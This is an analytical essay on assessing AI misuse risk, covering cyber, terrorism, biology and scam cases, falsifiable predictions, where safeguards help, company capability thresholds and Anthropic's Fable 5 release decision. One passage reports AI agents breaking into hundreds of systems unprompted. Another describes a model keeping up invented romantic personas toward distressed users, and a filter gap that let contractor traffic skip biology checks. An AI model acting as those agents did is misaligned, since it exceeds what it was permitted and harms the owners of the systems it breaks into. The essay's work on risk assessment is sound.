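Cyber misuse advanced faster than the cautious forecasts suggested. In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw no sign that models let complete novices carry out whole attacks. That November, Anthropic described a suspected state group using AI agents for most of an attack, and by the following spring the lone activist was working in a similar way. The method appears to have spread from a state to an individual in about six months, although the dates are only when Anthropic noticed. The activist may not have been a novice, and the September report describes no attack that depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers got in through familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and out-of-date software. The older view that AI adds labour more than new methods has held up quite well, but AI added more labour than expected.

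Terrorism is harder to judge. Broekaert and Clarke note that scholars have warned since at least 2018 that non-state groups would misuse AI. In May 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argued that many of the anticipated threats were still hypothetical, and noted that terrorists usually prefer cheap, reliable tools. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

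In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that the former Boko Haram members she interviewed in 2025 and early 2026 said they had begun using AI years before. Her interviews contradict the claim that terrorists' use of AI is hypothetical, but they fit the claim about cheap and reliable tools, because chatbots are now both. An assessor can't easily check what former fighters say about their own abilities. Still, their accounts are much better evidence of use than the US Government Accountability Office test that Juelich mentions, in which four chatbots produced viable attack plans for investigators.

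In biology, many warnings were about amateurs making known weapons, while the published cases involve professionals doing dual-use research. No major biological attack assisted by AI is known, but major biological attacks are rare, so this is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

Misuse for surveillance and conventional weapons was more surprising, because most safety testing had focused on biology, chemistry and cyber security. Anthropic's weapons cases include a group in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had apparently failed. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, which would mean hiring people who know about terrorism and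 conventional weapons.

Anthropic has since designed tests based on the misuse it observed. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), it had models link social media accounts that belonged to the same invented person. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to process a set of posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic says this matters because high labour costs, more than secrecy, used to protect people from being tracked. For weapons, it expects materials and manufacturing to remain an important constraint, which a simulator test can't measure.

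A list of AI incidents from 2026 would also include many that fit no misuse profile. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents from several leading companies broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems that year without anyone telling them to. An assessor should exclude these cases from a count of misuse but make sure that someone else counts them.

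### Writing a threat model that can be proved wrong

Past cases can't reveal a danger that hasn't occurred yet. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from experience the "Lucretius problem", and recommend systematically imagining catastrophes as well. But an imagined catastrophe can be so vague that no event would count against it, so it needs to come with predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

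The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI in the cyber, biological or chemical field may happen. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. Casper expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

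The thresholds are worth copying. If an attack injures 30 people and costs $200 million, nobody can claim that it was the major event they had predicted. Reusing the expectation about the model takes more care. After a disaster, people will be inclined to call any closed model that helped the attacker poorly safeguarded, and the prediction would then come true whatever happened. An assessor can prevent this by rating the safeguards of current models now and keeping the ratings. The assessor also has to decide how much help makes an attack "AI-enabled", since a bomber who asked a chatbot for a train timetable presumably shouldn't count. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, investigators may never find out which one it was, so the prediction should include a rule for that case.

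An assessment also needs rules for events that nearly match a prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question about whether a government would restrict an AI system's release. The US government later barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The Institute decided that this didn't count, because the models had already been released. A looser reading would have let forecasters claim success for something they hadn't predicted.

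A testable prediction about email fraud might be: "In 2027, investigators will find that a model wrote to the victim's staff in at least 20% of the invoice fraud cases that this police force solves. We think this is 70% likely. A figure below 5% would mean that we were wrong about the bottleneck." All the numbers here are illustrative. The police force has to agree to look for this, or the prediction will fail for lack of data. Predicting that "criminals will increasingly use AI" wouldn't help anyone, because it is nearly certain to come true.

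Stating a probability of 70% lets the assessor score the prediction afterwards. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the 20% threshold is reached, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if not, it is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better. One score proves very little, but someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so an assessor who averages 0.3 over 20 predictions should give less confident probabilities.

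When an attack may not happen for decades, an assessor has to make predictions about its earlier stages. The assessor could predict that, before 2029, no police investigation will find a person without scientific training who used a model and succeeded at laboratory work towards a biological weapon. A single such case would prove the prediction wrong, even if nobody had been hurt.

Written predictions also make it harder to overreact to a single dramatic event. In an article on past fears about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, the Combating Terrorism Center recalls that before the attacks of September 2001, senior American officials were so concerned about hostile states that they discounted al-Qaeda. The anthrax letters that followed within weeks then greatly influenced the government's thinking. An assessor who has written down in advance what one anthrax attack would and wouldn't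 show is more likely to adjust the assessment by the right amount.

### Revising a profile after a new report

Suppose an assessor wrote a profile of romance scams in late 2025. Anthropic had reported that August on a chatbot that scammers used to help write messages to their targets, so the profile has a person sending each message with a model's help. The assessor assumed that 20 groups used such tools, that each held 5,000 conversations a year, that 1% of the conversations led to a payment, and that the average loss was $500. These are illustrative figures, and they give

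20 × 5,000 × 0.01 × $500 = $500,000 a year.

The September 2026 report then describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The company advertised the service as fully human. It hired real people for the live video calls that the model couldn't make, and about a quarter of the profiles that users saw belonged to these hires.

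| Part of the profile | Late 2025 | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Small scam groups | Also companies with apps in the official stores |
| What the model does | Suggests messages for a person to send | Can hold the whole conversation |
| What people still do | Send messages, make calls, collect money | Make video calls and prove that somebody is real |
| How the victim loses money | A few large transfers | Also many small payments to keep chatting |
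| Other harm | Not listed | Deceiving people who are ill or in distress |

The last row is there because some users told their invented partners about serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character.

The assessor might be tempted to raise the number of conversations for all 20 groups. That would be a mistake, because the report describes one company and doesn't show that the others have changed. It is safer to keep the old estimate and add a second line for this kind of business. If the company reached 25,000 new people every two weeks and lasted 12 weeks before somebody stopped it, it would reach 150,000. Anthropic doesn't say how much they paid. If 10% of them spent $20 each, the extra loss would be

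150,000 × 0.10 × $20 = $300,000.

The total loss rises by 60%, to $800,000, while the number of conversations rises by 150%. The extra loss would be $60,000 if 2% of users paid and $900,000 if 30% did. The next step is therefore to find out what share of users pay, which app stores and payment companies are more likely to know than Anthropic is.

The report also allows a rough estimate of how much labour the model replaced. If a worker can send 500 messages a day, which is a guess, the company would have needed about 340 people working every day to send as many messages as Claude did. That is slightly more people than in the whole scam division in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues mapped.

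Some of the profile still holds. The assessor had listed the need to prove that somebody is real as a barrier that a text-producing model couldn't remove, and the fact that the company paid people to handle video calls supports that. In the revised profile, the assessor should state what would change this judgement, such as a scam in which software convincingly handles the calls as well.

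## Using the assessment to decide on release and safeguards

A finding about a model doesn't always lead to a decision about that model, so an assessor who has revised the romance scam profile still has to work out who could act on it. The developer can close the accounts of the company running the scam, but the company may come back through a reseller. App stores can remove its apps and payment companies can stop collecting its money, whichever model writes the messages.

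| What the assessment finds | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| The model adds little, even with its safeguards removed | Release it openly, with some allowance for better tools later |
| It helps with a harm, and filters can tell most harmful requests from ordinary ones | Offer it as a monitored service with safeguards |
| It helps with a harm, and harmful requests look like legitimate ones | Restrict that ability to vetted users |
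| The harm could be severe, and the tests or safeguards aren't ready | Delay |
| Somebody else controls the barrier that matters most | Warn them, whatever else the developer does |

A developer can combine several of these measures. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters on cyber security, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same parameters but fewer filters, went only to vetted partners that defend critical software. This gives the partners a chance to fix flaws before attackers with similar tools find them.

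### Where a safeguard does the most good

When every step of an attack has to succeed, halving the chance that any one step succeeds halves the chance that the attack does. The best place for a new safeguard therefore depends on which step can be made harder at a reasonable cost, and on how many attackers have to take that step.

In an illustrative case, 100 people want a model's help with a biological weapon and would then have to order DNA. Forty use a guarded model and 60 use an open-weight one. If the guarded model refuses 90% of those who ask, it stops 36 people. If DNA suppliers catch half of all orders, they stop 50 on their own, because they screen customers regardless of which model they used. The two measures together stop 68.

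Screening DNA orders wouldn't stop a state laboratory that already has the material, and suppliers have to keep their screening up to date. In the DNA design test that Anthropic now doubts, Mythos 5 got workable designs past at least one screening method for two of ten pathogens. Anthropic's threshold for even a low level of concern is all ten, but DNA suppliers still need to know about such a result.

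In a cyber attack, the bottleneck may be finding an unknown flaw. If a model removes that bottleneck, its refusals stop only the people using that model, while a patch protects against anyone trying to exploit the flaw. But the patch works only where it is installed, so a hospital with old machines may benefit more from tested backups. For the email fraud group, the useful measure is still a phone call to the supplier.

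Warnings can reveal a method, so a developer may have to send the details privately. For new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers.

### How three companies set their thresholds

Companies set capability thresholds to try to settle decisions about release and safeguards before they face the pressure of a launch. The company specifies a capability and says what it will do if a model has it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

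The table compares the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. OpenAI was rewriting its 2025 version in August 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | People with basic technical training get significant help with weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Novices get meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Actors with low to medium resources get enough help to add severe expected harm |
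| Higher threshold | A well-funded team can develop a new weapon without recruiting a scarce specialist | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can do the whole job with the right equipment | None |
| What follows | Filters, vetted exemptions and protection against theft, extended to more uses at the higher threshold | Safeguards before release, and at the higher threshold during development too | Stronger security, and a reviewed argument that release is safe |

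Anthropic defines its higher threshold most fully. The definition includes, for example, a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Critics can use these details to argue about whether a test resembled such a team. A threshold of "severe expected harm" is harder to check unless the company also publishes its scenarios.

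None of the three companies decides on the basis of a single test score. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert levels set below the threshold, and looks more closely when a model reaches an alert level. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence and the officer responsible for the policy decides.

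An automatic trigger would be harder to explain away than a judgement, but it can go off too early. In one of Anthropic's tests for the higher threshold, models predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Every model tested since Claude Sonnet 4.6 has outperformed the specialist software that Anthropic uses as its benchmark, although nobody thinks those models could replace a leading weapons scientist. The drawback of relying on judgement is that the people judging work for the company that wants to release the model.

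The companies also set thresholds for different harms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyber attacks, and Google DeepMind has one for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy has none for cyber attacks, though the company tests for them and filters them. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the missing threshold odd "even now". None of these frameworks has a threshold for romance scams or invoice fraud, which fall under ordinary usage rules, so a model can be below every threshold and still do a lot of damage.

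Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must then model how each scenario could lead to harm, using methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate in numbers or words how likely and how severe the harm would be.

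Companies following the code also set risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and allow a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, they can't release the model until they have reduced it. They send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow it faithfully and make different decisions about similar models.

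### The decision on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons, so it added protections as a precaution. By June 2026, it assumed the new model could give that kind of help, and the harder question was whether the model could stand in for a leading specialist.

Anthropic's strongest evidence that a model could remove barriers to misuse came from an earlier run of the crop protection exercise the company later used for Mythos 5.1. Three of the six teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams had 16 hours, or two eight-hour days, so they worked about 36 times as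 fast.

With only six teams, this result is suggestive at best. The model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the result could also be luck, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five if specialist training made no difference. The figure for speed again rests on the graders' estimate alone.

The opposing evidence came mainly from attempts to plan an attack. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced model user, worked on catastrophic scenarios. All of their plans had critical gaps. Reviewers said the model rarely produced an original idea, tended to propose elaborate designs over simple ones, and continued with plans after identifying flaws in them.

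Anthropic also urged caution about impressive results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because getting the best out of it in science takes expertise in both the science and the AI. The second reason isn't very reassuring here, since the team described in Anthropic's threshold could afford to hire that expertise. Anthropic also couldn't check whether any of the designs would work.

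Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but that this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing new weapons and materially improve their chances of success. It therefore gave Fable 5 filters that sent questions on almost all of biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also began setting up unfiltered access for vetted researchers.

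This is roughly what Anthropic's policy requires *above* the higher threshold, so the verdict made little difference to what the public could do with the model, though it mattered more for security. For models above that threshold, Anthropic recommends, but doesn't promise, security roughly in line with SL4, the level on RAND's security scale meant to stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. Mythos 5 doesn't have that level of security. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined, well-funded state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the parameters, but it didn't think such states were making this a priority.

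### What the August report added

Anthropic published its next full Risk Report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report included rough probabilities, set out by thezvi, for a catastrophe caused by a new weapon.

| What would have to happen | Anthropic's range |
|---|---|
| A given well-resourced actor tries to develop such a weapon | 1% to 10% |
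| The attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| Somebody uses the weapon or it escapes | 5% to 20% per decade |

For one actor, multiplying the highest figures gives a chance of one in 500, and multiplying the lowest gives one in 200,000. The overall range thezvi reports is one in 50 to one in 20,000 per decade. Both ends are ten times the single-actor figure, which would fit there being about ten such actors.

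thezvi thinks the figures are too low. States have tried to make such weapons before, and accidents with dangerous pathogens have happened too. The blogger also asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much the AI helps. That is the most useful objection for a release decision. A developer needs to know how much of the danger its model adds, and how much of that its filters would remove.

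An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the range. Suppose that blocking biology questions costs legitimate users $50 million a month, and that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The filters are worth having if they reduce the chance of the catastrophe by at least

$50 million / $10 trillion = 1 in 200,000 a month.

At the top of Anthropic's range, the total risk is about one in 6,000 a month, and the filters are worth using if they remove only 3% of it. At the bottom, the total risk is about one in 2.4 million a month, and the filters wouldn't be worth using even if they removed all of it. Anthropic therefore can't decide from these numbers alone. The deciding reason to block is that an epidemic is irreversible, whereas Anthropic can loosen a filter later.

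The August report also described a gap in filtering. Traffic from outside contractors who gave feedback on models was labelled for internal use, so the biology filters never checked it. According to thezvi, this went on for almost a year and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. An assessor should allow for such failures as well as for people who trick the filter. If a filter catches 99% of harmful requests but is accidentally off for 1% of traffic, it misses about 2% overall, and about half of those misses happen because it was off.

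Anthropic still rated the biological risk as low but not negligible. In September it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards and said it held its judgement about new weapons "with some uncertainty".

### What restriction costs, and who pays

Much ordinary biology looks superficially dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from toxic components of snake venom. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A filter that blocks anything resembling weapons work will also block some of this ordinary work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi described the range of blocked questions as "sometimes comically" broad.

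Anthropic says it knew the broad biology filter on Fable 5 would frustrate people, but that a narrower one wasn't ready and waiting for it would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing the model with the broad filter let programmers and lawyers use it while biologists waited. On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the filter with one that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mainly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. The new filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admitted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

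Even a much better filter mostly blocks innocent people. Suppose one in 100,000 of the questions blocked at launch came from someone dangerous. If a new filter still catches all of those and blocks 85% fewer questions overall, one in 15,000 blocked questions comes from someone dangerous. Blocking the other 14,999 still inconveniences the people who asked them, though only modestly when an older model can answer well enough.

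Vetted access reduces the burden of safeguards on some researchers. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards, but a large drug company will probably find it easier to get through than a student or a small laboratory in a poor country. Credentials also aren't enough to decide who should get access, since the users in Anthropic's published biology cases were working scientists. Access is unequal among people who defend computer systems too. Fable 5 passes security questions to a weaker model, so a small company's only security engineer gets less help than one of Anthropic's partners does.

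An open release would avoid these problems, because nobody would need a company's permission. Researchers could also study the model directly and keep using it after the developer stopped supporting it. These are good reasons to publish a model that adds little to what people can already download. They are much weaker for a model like Mythos 5, at least until defenders have had time to prepare, because the developer can't withdraw the model once it is published and could still publish it after waiting.

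### Excuses for secrecy and for haste

A company can use a threat model to justify things it wanted to do anyway, such as keeping information secret. The most worrying test results are also the hardest to publish, so readers often have to trust a company that may benefit from looking powerful or from keeping its technology to itself. Critics raised much the same concern about OpenAI in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2. To address this, Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists, aims to give a brief reason for it, and shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Those employees can object, but outsiders still can't check what was removed.

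The other is haste. thezvi objects that Anthropic has narrowed its threshold for new weapons to models that can replace scarce specialists, which leaves out models that help in other ways. The blogger wants companies to honour a threshold even after they decide it was badly drawn, because otherwise they'll find a reason to change it whenever it gets in the way of a launch. But thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about what to release, and credits Anthropic with disclosing embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet about.

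Anthropic replies that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, so its thresholds have to rest on arguments. The virus shell test suggests this is right. But a flexible threshold restrains a company only if outsiders can challenge its arguments.

The biology filter shows how hard it is to separate caution from haste. It blocked far more than it needed to, which was cautious, but Anthropic also says it put coverage ahead of precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly".

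### A checklist for someone else's assessment

1. Who is the actor? The assessment should give the actor's skills, money and aims in enough detail that a reader can say which tests apply. "Malicious users" isn't enough.

2. Does it follow the whole chain? A model that designs something well may not help anyone to make it, spread it or avoid arrest. The author should say which steps nobody tested.

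3. What is the baseline, and from what date? "No significant uplift" could mean compared with a library, with the AI of 2023 or with last month's best open-weight model.

4. Was the test fair? The participants should resemble the actor and have realistic time and tools, and some of them should work without the model. The reader also needs to know whether the safeguards were on.

5. How uncertain is the result? A range is most useful when the author says whether the decision would be the same at both ends of it.

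6. When was it done, and what would reopen it? Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, so a reader has to know which version applied. The tests age too. MCNAIR, which reviewed the biology decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May. Good triggers include a more capable model, a new way of using the old one, and a case of misuse that the assessment said was unlikely.

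7. Who checked it, and what did they see? METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report with access to unpublished material, but that part was about automated research, so the review is no evidence about biology. Anthropic's oversight trust can ask for an outside review of any section, and thezvi reports that it hadn't done so for the August report. A good reviewer has no financial interest in the developer and doesn't depend on it for future work.
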